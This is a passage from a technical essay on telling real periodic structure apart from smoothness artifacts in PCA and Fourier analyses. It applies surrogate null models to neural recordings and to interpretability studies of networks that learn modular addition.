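Finding the same waves in new data does not show that they reflect a cycle. Half of the dimensions of a random walk form another random walk, so PCA on each half returns the same waves, and the agreement confirms only that both halves are smooth. The full sequence of components is more informative. When smoothness produces the waves, each component has a higher frequency than the one before it and explains less variance, so a strong wave that breaks this order needs another explanation. A fuller test compares the data with smoothness-matched surrogates, which neuroscientists have developed several methods to generate.

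### What an arc can still reveal

An arc can carry real information about order. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* examines the horseshoes that appear when biologists run PCA on gene activity in single cells. In its simulations, horseshoes appeared when activity shifted gradually from one cell to the next, but not when the genes and cells formed separate blocks. Sorting the matrix of data from early human embryos revealed a similar gradual band. The paper therefore argues that the shape is meaningful. This is compatible with the random-walk result, since both trace the arc to gradual change along a sequence, and neither makes the arc evidence of a cycle.

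The turning point of the arc can also carry information. In an ordinary random walk, component 2 turns exactly halfway along, so finding a turn there says nothing about the process. But suppose the sequence stands still for its first half and takes random steps only in its second. Let s be the distance into the moving half, from 0 to ½, and let c be the value of a component during the still half. The long-sequence version of the wave equation above gives

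$$u(s)=c\left[\cos\omega s-\frac{\omega}{2}\sin\omega s\right],\qquad \tan\frac{\omega}{2}=-\frac{\omega}{2}$$

The sine term comes from the weight of all the items that stood still, and the condition on ω makes the curve level off at the end of the sequence. The second solution, ω ≈ 9.83, belongs to component 2, which turns at s ≈ 0.18, or 68% of the way through the sequence. Half of the total movement has occurred by 75%, so the turn has shifted most of the way from the middle of the sequence to the midpoint of the change. A turn far from the middle of the sequence suggests that the rate of change is uneven. The turn is only an approximate marker, though, and a researcher who believes it marks a new stage should look for an independent measurement that changes at the same place.

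### A network trained on atomic nuclei

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) raised the phantom oscillation objection to their own results. They trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons (1 to 118) and neutrons (0 to 178). The networks learned an embedding vector for each number. In the first three principal components, the embeddings formed a helix that rose as the number increased.

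Their first reply was that the components matter for the network's predictions. When they kept only the first few components at a given layer and set the rest to zero, the network retained most of its accuracy. This shows that the network relies on those directions, but it doesn't answer the objection that phantom oscillations look periodic when they aren't. A smooth curve with no periodicity would pass the same test. The leading components of a random walk also contain most of what distinguishes its items, so a network that took the walk as its input could depend on them heavily.

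The other reply was that one component separates the embeddings of even proton numbers from those of odd ones. This split has a physical explanation, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs. A random walk has almost no power in this alternation, which is the fastest possible wave, with $k = N/2$ and $4\sin^2(\pi k/N)=4$. Its power is ¼ out of a total of about $N^2/12$, a share of $3/N^2$. For 118 proton numbers, this is 0.02%, compared with 0.85% for shuffled numbers. A split among the first three components must therefore come from something other than smoothness.

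A real even-odd split doesn't show that the helix is also real. Suppose we generate a random walk through the 118 proton numbers and add an offset in a new direction, positive for even numbers and negative for odd ones, with 10% of the walk's variance. The walk's second wave holds 15% of that variance and its third holds 6.8%, so the offset becomes the third component. The plot will then show an arc in components 1 and 2 that comes only from the random walk, and a genuine even-odd split in component 3, where Kitouni and colleagues also found theirs.

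Their measure of order, which counts how often the first component increases from one number to the next, has a similar limitation. Networks that scored higher made better predictions on nuclei left out of training, which is good evidence that smooth embeddings help. But a high-dimensional random walk would also score almost perfectly without a helix, because its first component runs steadily from one end to the other.

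Kitouni and colleagues have better evidence for the helix elsewhere in the paper. They fitted a helix to the embeddings and changed its shape. Lengthening it shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, and widening it made them fall off more sharply on either side of the most stable nuclei. The network therefore responds to position across the helix as well as along it, although it might respond similarly to a bent arc. When they trained networks on one property at a time, the helix appeared only for binding energy. The other networks would be close to a matched control if their embeddings were equally smooth, but Kitouni and colleagues report that numerical order was partly present in many of them, which suggests that at least some were less smooth.

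The frequencies of the components distinguish a helix from a random walk more clearly. In a helix whose axis lies along component 1, components 2 and 3 oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, and have similar variance. In a random walk, component 2 makes one cycle and component 3 makes one and a half, with variances in the ratio 9 to 4. Viewed along the first axis, the walk's self-crossing loop looks much like a single turn of a helix, so an embedding that makes only one turn could be either. Several turns at one shared frequency would rule out a random walk.

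## Brain recordings: rotations tested against smoothness-matched surrogates

Neural activity recorded from the motor cortex completed little more than one turn, and neuroscientists' dispute over this rotation produced the most developed surrogates for this kind of problem.

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues recorded neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys reaching for targets. The firing rates of all the neurons at one moment form a vector, so each reach traces a path through a space with one dimension per neuron. Although the reaches weren't rhythmic, the paths rotated for 1 to 1.5 cycles, in the same direction for every reach. Churchland and colleagues took this as evidence that the motor cortex is a dynamical system, whose present state largely determines its next one. The rival view is that each neuron is tuned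 to features of the movement, such as hand velocity.

To find the rotations, they developed a method called jPCA. It subtracts each neuron's average over all reaches at every moment, reduces the data to the top six principal components, and fits one equation to every reach:

$$\dot{x}=Mx,\qquad M^{\top}=-M$$

Here x is the state and $\dot{x}$ its rate of change. The condition on M implies $x^{\top}Mx=0$, so the change is always at right angles to the state, as it is when a point moves around a circle. The method then plots the plane in which the fitted rotation is strongest. Across nine datasets, this plane held 28% of the variance on average. That is a large part of the activity, but it does not measure rotation, since components 2 and 3 together held 29%. The better evidence for rotation is that a single M fitted 27 to 108 different reaches in each dataset.

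A table of weekday vectors has only one path, and a fit of this kind to one path can be empty. Take any seven vectors in general position, subtract their average, and let A be the linear map that sends each of the first six days to the next day. Such a map always exists, because the first six centred vectors are linearly independent. The seven centred vectors add up to zero, so A also sends Sunday to Monday:

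$$Ax_6=-\sum_{n=0}^{5}Ax_n=-\sum_{n=1}^{6}x_n=x_0$$

Applying A seven times therefore returns every day to itself. Seven random vectors follow this cyclic rule perfectly, in any order.

### Sequences that look like rotations

Churchland and colleagues compared the recordings with simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity, and with others tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither simulation produced consistent rotations, and neither did the monkeys' muscle activity. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, weakened that comparison by showing that simulated velocity-tuned neurons can produce rotations if the delay between firing and movement differs from neuron to neuron. They still favoured the dynamical account, partly because of a permutation test that reassigned each neuron's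 activity among the reaches while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. The test showed that the rotations in the velocity simulation did not depend specifically on how activity was arranged across reaches.

Lebedev and colleagues objected more broadly in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* (2019) that rotations appear whenever neurons reach their peak firing in the same sequence across conditions. A rather arbitrary simulation with such a sequence was enough to produce them. They also used linear regression to draw Lissajous curves from Churchland's data. The regression result is less relevant to jPCA, because regression towards a chosen target has the same freedom that allowed random vectors to be placed on a heptagon, while jPCA can use only patterns in the top six components. The result about firing order is more serious, because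 the claim that neurons peak in a fixed order is much weaker than the claim that they form a dynamical system.

When neurons peak in a fixed order, the population state follows a curved path, so the rotation exists in the data, and the dispute is over what causes it. Dyer and Kording therefore overstate this work when they cite it as showing that jPCA can find rotations that don't exist.

*Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* (2015), a study of people with the motor neuron disease ALS, followed Churchland and colleagues in running three shuffle controls. One inverted the pattern on each electrode for half of the conditions, and the rotations disappeared. Complicated responses on single electrodes are therefore not enough to produce rotations. But the inversion also disrupts the correlations between electrodes, so it leaves open whether smooth, correlated firing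 would be enough.

### Surrogates that keep the covariances

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) built surrogates for exactly that explanation. *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, an editorial on their method, describes its purpose as providing a suitable null distribution for population activity. The method treats a recording as a three-way table Z, with one entry for each time t, neuron j and condition c. After removing the average at each time, for each neuron and for each condition, it computes a covariance between times,

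$$\Sigma^{T}_{ts}=\sum_{j}\sum_{c}Z_{tjc}\,Z_{sjc}$$

and two others of the same form, between neurons and between conditions. It then draws random tables from the probability distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the least additional structure, among those that match the means and covariances on average. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* (2021) uses the method in three strengths, which preserve the covariance between times alone, between times and neurons, or between all three.

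Even the strictest version doesn't preserve whether the reaches rotate in the same direction, because the means and covariances don't determine it. For example, two neurons might go through one full cycle in each of four reaches, which start a quarter turn apart and all rotate anticlockwise. Reversing the rotation in two reaches that start opposite each other leaves all the means and all three covariances unchanged, but the two directions cancel and jPCA finds no common rotation. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* (2019) applies the same reasoning to people with paralysis as they spoke words aloud, testing whether rotations are surprising given how smooth the activity is across time, recording channels and words.

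*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) applied this test with 1,000 surrogates. Rotations in the full population of neurons passed, but they failed when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle or movement signals. Failure in a small sample is therefore weak evidence against rotation. Passing the test doesn't show that the motor cortex generates the rotation alone, because a controller that responds to feedback from the body could also explain it.

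*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* (2016) compares how simple the data are along different sides of the three-way table, which doesn't require choosing a plane. The recordings from visual cortex were all simplest across neurons, while those from motor cortex were all simplest across conditions. Among existing models of motor cortex, only the dynamical ones reproduced the motor pattern. This supports the dynamical account without relying on jPCA, although it doesn't show that the dynamics must be rotations.

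### A ring in the entorhinal cortex

In *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, Gonzalo Cogno, Obenhaus and colleagues (2023) found a ring that is harder to explain as an artifact of PCA. They recorded hundreds of cells at a time in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation and memory, while mice ran on a wheel in darkness for 30 or 60 minutes. The activity formed a ring in the plane of the first two principal components. When they sorted the cells by their angles in this plane, they saw activity sweep through the population over tens of seconds to minutes and then repeat.

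Sorting by angle always produces some order, so the researchers repeated it on shuffled data. One shuffle shifted each cell's activity by a different random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning. This kept each cell's oscillation but broke the timing between cells, and the sequences were no longer evident. A second shuffle scrambled each cell's time bins independently, which also destroyed the individual oscillations. In the unshuffled data, the sequences also appeared when the researchers ranked cells by their correlation with one chosen cell instead of using components.

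The number of turns is stronger evidence against smoothness as the explanation. In a random walk, the first principal component completes half a cycle over the whole recording and the second completes one. The mice produced 421 complete sequences, or turns, in 15 sessions, an average of 28 per session.

Gonzalo Cogno and colleagues also sorted the cells separately on each half of a session. Distances between cells in one order correlated with those in the other at 0.17 to 0.53, while the 95th percentile for random orders was at most 0.013. If every cell followed its own independent random walk, the steps in the first half would not predict those in the second, and the correlation would be near zero. Cells with correlated steps could stay close in both halves without any cycle, so this check shows that the order is stable but not that it is cyclic.

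As a further control, the researchers ran the same analysis on recordings from two other brain areas. To score each session, they divided pairs of cells into 11 groups by the angle between them and counted the groups in which the delays between cells were periodic. The scores in entorhinal cortex split into two clusters, which any threshold between 0.27 and 0.72 would have separated. Oscillatory sequences appeared in 15 of 27 entorhinal sessions, compared with none of 25 in the neighbouring parasubiculum and none of 19 in visual cortex. Some cells in both control areas also oscillated slowly, so passing slow activity through PCA does not automatically produce the ring.

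The test of single cells is less secure. It cut each cell's activity into epochs of length W, shuffled the epochs 200 times, and counted the cell as oscillatory if its spectral peak exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled power at the same frequency. The result depended heavily on W:

| Epoch length | Cells counted as oscillatory, out of 6,231 |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 99% |
| 10 seconds | 99% |
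| 20 seconds | 91% |
| 50 seconds | 74% |
| 100 seconds | 56% |

Shuffling short epochs destroys nearly all smoothness, so almost any slow signal passes the test. Long epochs contain much of the oscillation, so the shuffled data retain some of what the null model is supposed to remove. The main text reports the 20-second result. Gonzalo Cogno and colleagues put the chance level at 5%, but the real one is higher, because the test picks the frequency at which the real cell's power peaks and compares it with the shuffled power at that same frequency. If ten independent frequencies had the same distribution of power, a cell with no oscillation would pass 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% of the time. Comparing the real peak with the highest peak in each shuffle would remove this bias.

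Researchers can also apply the epoch shuffle to number tokens by cutting the integers into blocks and shuffling the blocks. The block length should not be a multiple of the period being tested. With blocks of 20 and a period of 10, for example, every number would keep its position within the cycle and the spike would not change.

### A first-order autoregressive surrogate

No interpretability paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested network activations against smoothness-matched surrogates of the kinds described here. Elsayed and Cunningham's method doesn't transfer directly to a table of one vector per item. Such a table has only one condition, with items in place of times, so the covariance between times becomes the matrix of inner products between items, which already contains the ring. If the weekdays form a perfect heptagon, for example, every surrogate has all its variance at frequency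 1. Simpler methods that use item order in place of time avoid this problem if their surrogates preserve less of the data's structure.

The simplest is a first-order autoregressive process, which is the walk with a fading memory described earlier, with φ = 1 − α and the steps rescaled so that all items have the same expected squared length:

$$s_0=\varepsilon_0,\qquad s_n=\varphi s_{n-1}+\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}\;\varepsilon_n$$

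The $\varepsilon_n$ are independent random vectors, and $\varphi$ sets how similar neighbours are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Items $h$ places apart have similarity $\varphi^h$, so nothing makes the sequence return to its start.

To choose φ, compute a neighbour ratio r for the real vectors: the mean squared distance between neighbours in item order, divided by the mean squared distance over all pairs. This is safer than matching correlations, because subtracting the average makes even unrelated vectors negatively correlated when there are only a few of them. The surrogate's ratio, using expected squared distances, is

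$$r(\varphi)=\frac{1-\varphi}{1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{h=1}^{N-1}(N-h)\varphi^h}$$

Solve this for φ, generate a thousand or more sequences, and run the complete analysis on each. For a long sequence the expected power at frequency k, relative to the average over all frequencies, is

$$S_k=\frac{1-\varphi^2}{1-2\varphi\cos(2\pi k/N)+\varphi^2}$$

This curve falls smoothly as k rises and has no spikes, so it is a suitable null model for testing a spike. With 1,000 integers and φ = 0.9, the surrogate's expected power at k = 100 (a period of 10) is 0.54 times the average. A spike there with twenty times the average power would be about 37 times the expected power. At k = 1, the same power would be unremarkable, because the surrogate's expected power is nearly as high.

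The surrogates should also vary in the right number of dimensions. If there are too many, the spectrum hardly varies from one surrogate to the next, and small departures look significant. With only seven items, copying the covariance between the columns of the real matrix gives too few. If that covariance has five equally strong directions, seven unrelated vectors drawn from it have an effective dimension of only about 2.7. It is better to draw the vectors in D equally strong directions and adjust D until the surrogates have the same effective dimension as the data. For seven unrelated vectors, an effective dimension of 5 requires D to be about 33. The share at frequency 1 then has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 in 4,096 dimensions. This greater variation in fewer dimensions is also why the motor cortex result could lose significance when the researchers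 used fewer neurons.

### A Gaussian process with a fitted similarity function

Some sequences are smoother than any autoregressive surrogate of this type. For seven items, as φ approaches 1, r falls from 1 towards 0.375, its value for a random walk. A regular heptagon has r = 0.32, so no value of φ matches it.

A Gaussian process allows a more flexible similarity function C(h), which gives the similarity of items h places apart, with C(0) = 1. A common choice is

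$$C(h)=e^{-h^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

where ℓ sets how far the similarity extends. Fill an N × N matrix with the values C(|m − n|), factor it as $LL^{\top}$, and multiply L by a table of independent normal numbers with N rows and D columns. The rows of the result are the surrogate items. Their expected spectrum, for any length of sequence, is

$$\mathbb{E}P_k=D\left[1+2\sum_{h=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{h}{N}\right)C(h)\cos\frac{2\pi kh}{N}\right]$$

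Setting $C(h)=\varphi^h$ gives the autoregressive surrogate. ℓ must be about 1.45 days to match the heptagon's neighbour ratio. The next table compares expected power at frequency 1 with expected variance for seven items.

| Sequence | Neighbour ratio r | Share at frequency 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated vectors | 1.00 | 33% |
| Autoregressive, φ = 0.5 | 0.66 | 56% |
| Open random walk | 0.38 | 66% |
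| Gaussian process, ℓ = 1.45 | 0.32 | 80% |
| Regular heptagon | 0.32 | 100% |

A share of 75% for weekdays would be more than twice the shuffled average, but a smooth, open sequence whose neighbours are as close as those on a heptagon produces an even higher share. The distance from Sunday to Monday better distinguishes an open sequence from a heptagon. In this Gaussian process, the expected squared distance between those two days is 4.7 times that between other neighbours, while on the heptagon the two are equal.

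The similarity function must fall steadily as the separation between integers grows. The power at each frequency depends only on the average inner product at each separation, so a function fitted freely at every separation reproduces the entire spectrum. If the integers have a period of 10, their similarity rises again at separations of 10, 20 and 30, and a function flexible enough to follow those rises will put the resulting spectral spike into every surrogate. The spike in the real data will then not stand out against the surrogates, even though the period is real.

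### Phase randomization

Theiler and colleagues' 1992 method makes the same problem exact. Take the Fourier transform of each column, keep the size of every coefficient, and turn its phase by a random angle:

$$\tilde{F}^{(j)}_k=F^{(j)}_k\,e^{i\alpha^{(j)}_k}$$

The coefficient at N − k gets the opposite angle so that the result is real, and the coefficient at k = 0 does not change. If N is even, the coefficient at N/2 can only keep or reverse its sign. The inverse transform gives a new sequence whose columns keep their original power spectra.

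Phase randomization cannot test whether a spike is too large, because the spike has the same height in the data and in every surrogate. All B surrogates tie with the data, so the p-value is (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1 however large the spike is. The same applies to the share at frequency 1. Gonzalo Cogno and colleagues shifted each cell's activity by its own random amount, which is a special case of phase randomization in which the angles are proportional to k. This method too can test only relations between cells.

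What phase randomization tests depends on whether the columns share their angles. Giving each column its own angles breaks the timing between columns. In high dimensions, this is a poor null model for a circle because the randomization can itself produce one. A circle needs a sine and a cosine in different directions. Suppose the weekdays move out and back along one direction, and that direction is spread over thousands of columns. Random phases turn some columns into sines and others into cosines, in about equal amounts, so the surrogate becomes a nearly perfect circle and is more circular than the data.

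Applying independent phase shifts to two principal components instead has another flaw. PCA makes its components uncorrelated, so if both contain only frequency 1, they must be a quarter of a cycle apart. That offset is therefore evidence only that they share a frequency.

With shared angles, all columns turn together at each frequency. This preserves the covariance between columns. It also preserves any ring, because each day moves the same distance around it. It disrupts the alignment between frequencies that places a sudden change at a particular point in the sequence. The surrogates have no special starting point, so on average the step from Sunday to Monday is as long as any other. Surrogates with shared angles can therefore test whether a sequence that looks like a ring has a gap. For seven days spaced one unit apart along a line, the squared steps around the week add up to 42, and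 the jump from Sunday back to Monday accounts for 36 of that. Every surrogate keeps the total of 42, but the squared jump averages 6.

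## Modular addition networks before and after training

Much simpler null models than these surrogates are enough to judge a spike in small networks that learn to add with wraparound (modulo 113, 100 + 20 = 7). *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how one of these networks does the addition, and it is probably the best case for treating a few dominant frequencies as a real finding.

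Their network was a one-layer transformer. Each number was a single token with its own 128-dimensional embedding, and the MLP after the attention layer had 512 neurons. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized those pairs but answered the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

The finished network turns addition into rotation. For a few frequencies k, with $w_k=2\pi k/113$, the embedding of a contains $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$. Attention and the MLP multiply these by the matching terms for b to get the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. The score for each candidate answer c, called its logit, is then approximately

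$$\sum_k\alpha_k\cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum at the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at k = 35, so adding the two cosines separates it from the right answer.

The embedding had noticeable power at only six of the 56 frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so a spike in an embedding's spectrum can have little effect on later computation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial in sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

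### Compared with random and smooth embeddings

Random embeddings spread their variance evenly over the 56 frequencies, about 1.8% each. In 128 dimensions the shares vary little, and the five largest add up to about 10%. Nanda and colleagues plot the trained network's components but don't state their combined share. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) gives figures for addition modulo 97. The top five frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's power in a transformer and about 75% in two networks without attention, compared with roughly 11% for random embeddings. Each figure comes from one training run. The transformer's top five also include frequency 0, which reflects the average embedding rather than differences between numbers. Even if frequency 0 held half the power, the other four would account for 97% of the variance across numbers.

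Smoothness can't explain the pattern either. In a random walk through 113 numbers, frequency 1 accounts for about 61% of the variance and the five key frequencies together account for 0.6%. In random embeddings, those five would account for 8.9%, so a smooth sequence is even less like the trained network than random embeddings are.

The key frequencies also change with the random seed. Four more runs of the same set-up used {2, 9, 19, 31}, {40, 44, 53}, {31, 45, 49, 52} and {17, 32, 42, 51}. No non-zero frequency is special to the task. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero m keeps a + b = c true modulo 113, and because 113 is prime, some m turns any non-zero frequency into any other. Across the five runs, 31, 42 and 52 each appear twice. Independent random choices would produce 2.8 such matches on average.

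The same calculation can also check claims that networks agree. Manir and Rupa note that their two networks without attention share frequencies 6 and 21, and take this to suggest a common solution. Two sets of five frequencies drawn at random from 48 share at least two about 8% of the time. Both runs used seed 0, so they may not have been independent.

Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the power was in a few Fourier components. The coefficient is the average difference between the sizes of two components, divided by twice their mean size. It equals 0 if all components have the same size and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all of the total size. During training it rose slowly at first and then sharply between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost its memorized answers. In their other runs that generalized and used weight decay (a penalty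 that shrinks the weights), the embedding's final Gini coefficient was between 0.55 and 0.80.

These Gini coefficients are far above the value of about 0.03 for random embeddings. But the random walk, whose component sizes are proportional to $1/\sin(\pi k/113)$, has a coefficient of about 0.54, and two of the two-layer transformers reached only 0.55 and 0.56. The coefficient doesn't depend on which frequencies are large, so a few scattered spikes can have the same value as a smooth curve. It can also be low in a network that works. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, answered at least 99.6% of test pairs correctly with embedding coefficients of only 0.19 to 0.26.

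### Fisher's test for one neuron

The top frequency's share varies much more for a single neuron than for a whole embedding. With b fixed, a neuron has 113 activations, one for each value of a. The statistician Ronald Fisher developed a test for hidden periods that shows how large the top frequency's share might be if these activations are white noise (independent normal values with the same variance).

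Each frequency's power is the sum of two squared normal variables with equal variance, so it follows an exponential distribution. The 56 shares then behave like the pieces of a stick broken at 55 random points. The first piece is longer than x only if all 55 breaks fall beyond x, which has probability $(1-x)^{55}$. Every piece has the same distribution, so

$$\Pr(\text{largest share}>x)\le 56\,(1-x)^{55}$$

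The bound is very nearly exact at the thresholds that matter, because two shares of that size rarely occur together. Setting it to 0.05 gives

$$x=1-\left(\frac{0.05}{56}\right)^{1/55}\approx 12\%$$

The Bonferroni correction for testing all 512 neurons raises the threshold to about 21%. The correction remains valid even though the neurons are not independent, since they share the same embeddings. Assuming normality is less safe for these neurons because they output zero whenever their input is negative. Shuffling each neuron's 113 values gives a threshold without that assumption.

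A perfectly periodic neuron can score below 100%. If a neuron receives a cosine and sets its negative values to zero, about 84% of the neuron's variance is at the cosine's own frequency and 15% is at twice that frequency. The 12% and 21% thresholds are both far below 84%.

The figure of 85% for 433 neurons needs a different baseline, because it covers all pairs of a and b. The polynomial contains at most 12 independent waves, so it would explain about 12/12,768, or 0.1%, of the variance of shuffled activations. An untrained neuron is a stricter comparison. If attention starts out nearly even, the neuron's input is roughly a random value for a plus a random value for b. Most of its variance therefore depends on one number at a time and divides among the 56 frequencies. The largest of 56 random shares averages

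$$\frac{1}{56}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{56}\right)\approx 8\%$$

which is eighty times the shuffled figure but still a small fraction of 85%.

### Keeping and removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network needs its key frequencies. Removing any one of them from the logits raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. Part of this contrast is automatic, because deleting a component with almost no power can hardly change the logits. A more informative test was to keep the key frequencies and delete nearly everything else. This lowered the loss by 70%, from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $7.2\times10^{-8}$, so the rest of the signal was slightly harmful.

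They also found that ten directions in the space of neuron activity, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, feed the output. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of ln 113 = 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. In the four other runs, deleting the key frequencies from the logits produced losses between 6.5 and 11.

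Five cosines of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ explained 95% of the variance in the trained network's logits. Shuffled logits are too weak a baseline because the task itself makes a correct network's output depend on a + b − c. A better baseline is a perfect lookup table that gives the right answer a high score and all others the same low score. Its scores form a single sharp peak, which contains all 56 frequencies equally, so any five explain 8.9% of the variance. The trained network is as accurate as the lookup table but concentrates most of its logit variance in five frequencies.

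Training on the task isn't enough to produce the pattern. A network trained without weight decay memorized its training pairs but never generalized, and Nanda and colleagues found no sign of the rotation circuit in it. This network has the same architecture, data and training objective as the successful one, so it is a better-matched control than an untrained network.

Fu and colleagues cite this work as an example of inferring modular structure from a Fourier spectrum, which they call unreliable. Their objection applies to the spectra, but the evidence for the modulo 113 network also comes from ablations, which test whether the network uses the frequencies that spike in its spectrum.

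### When an untrained network is already periodic

The embeddings in these networks start as independent random vectors, so for them the untrained-network baseline is the same as the random-vector null. Nothing in the architecture encodes that 5 comes after 4. Swapping any two numbers before training leaves the network's statistical properties unchanged, so any preferred frequency must come from training.

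This changes if numbers enter the network one digit at a time. If the numbers 000 to 999 are written as three tokens each, part of an untrained network's activation at the last token depends only on the last digit, so it repeats every ten numbers. Across the 1,000 numbers, that part can have power only at frequencies 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, which correspond to periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2.

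If the activation depends only on the last digit, the five frequencies with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2 hold all the variance. With ten random digit vectors, each of the first four holds on average 2/9 (22%) of the variance, and period 2 holds 1/9 (11%). The average for shuffled numbers is 0.2%, so period 10 exceeds it more than a hundredfold even in an untrained network.

Attention also brings in the earlier digits, which lowers these shares. But if the last digit contributes only a tenth of the total variance, the period-10 frequency still has 2.2%, about eleven times the shuffled average. The period would be highly significant in a shuffled-order test, and only the untrained network would show that it comes from decimal notation. This explanation doesn't apply to the spikes in pretrained models' embeddings of whole-number tokens, because the models don't build those embeddings from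 digits.

Training could still have a measurable effect. Random digit vectors divide the last-digit variance among five frequencies, but if the ten digits lie on a circle in numerical order, all of it is at period 10. The share of variance at each frequency is therefore a better statistic than the total across all five.

A Fourier fit to only ten digits needs a baseline. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) fits Fourier waves to the activations and weights of a small transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers. It uses frequencies 0, 1, 2 and 5, which give a constant and five waves. When ten values are shuffled at random, five waves explain an average of 5/9, or 56%, of their variance. The fits become perfect when the paper adds frequencies 3 and 4, but these complete the Fourier basis, which fits any ten values perfectly.

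Tokenization also affects which frequencies training produces. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition without wraparound. When every number was a single token, the result depended on the optimizer and the seed. One optimizer produced peaks unrelated to periods 2, 5 and 10, while with the other only one of two seeds generalized. Sums up to 999 are the same whether the network adds modulo 1000 or modulo 1111, so the data don't determine a modulus. When numbers spanned several three-digit tokens, each output token was a sum modulo 1000, and both optimizers produced the same sharp peaks.

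No research from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured periodic structure in an untrained transformer. The closest recent measurement concerns a different property. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) trained a probe to detect which of an AI agent's tool calls, such as looking up an order, depend on earlier ones. On activations from Qwen3-32B with random weights, the probe scored 0.755 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe given only five numbers describing the calls' positions, and no network activations, scored 0.792.

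The untrained network also scored 0.159 higher than 200 random relabellings (p < 0.005, about the smallest p-value that 200 relabellings allow). Structure that exists in the input before any training can therefore pass a shuffled-label control. Periodic structure from digit tokens would also pass.

### Similar circles, different algorithms

A trained network that passes all these comparisons may still use its circles in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and described two algorithms that start from the same circular embeddings. The Clock adds the angles of a and b, as Nanda and colleagues described, which requires multiplying the two inputs. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle. For a given sum, the midpoints of all pairs lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by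 identifying the line.

The two algorithms give different logits at each frequency:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr)\qquad\text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. The Pizza algorithm is therefore unreliable for those pairs and needs several circles, so that pairs opposite on one are not opposite on others. One such network was right on 32.8% of pairs with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

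In that network, which had constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from each isolated circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. If the outputs followed the Pizza formula exactly, the best multiple of the Clock formula would still explain $(2/\pi)^2/(1/2)$, or about 81%, of the variance, because both formulas contain the same cosine. A good fit to the logits is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm until a rival formula has been fitted too.

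Many successful networks did not have circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues took the first four principal components of each embedding, measured the share of each component's Fourier power at its strongest frequency, and averaged the four shares. They called a network circular if the average was at least 99.5%. Of the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy, 34% were circular, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged numbers along lines or curves resembling Lissajous figures.

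Random embeddings would score about 14% on this measure, so a much lower cut-off would exclude chance. But an open random walk would score about 81%, because its second and fourth components are complete waves and its first and third score 72% and 53% at their best frequencies. The strict cut-off also excludes the open walk, but it would not exclude a closed random walk, whose components are all complete waves.

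Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, they reanalysed one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the neurons by frequency and ran PCA on the neurons' inputs. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance and the pairs filled the same disc, the shape that adding two points on a circle produces. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

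*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes both as versions of one procedure. A neuron with frequency 15 modulo 59 has a period of 59/15, or about 3.9, so it responds about equally to numbers four apart and approximately detects a remainder after division by four. Neurons at different frequencies detect different approximate remainders, and the network combines them to identify the sum.

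Even on this unified account, a circle in the embedding doesn't determine the shape of the representation that follows. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained two simpler networks. One that adds the embeddings of a and b produced the disc, while one that places them side by side produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needed four components with about 25% of the variance each.

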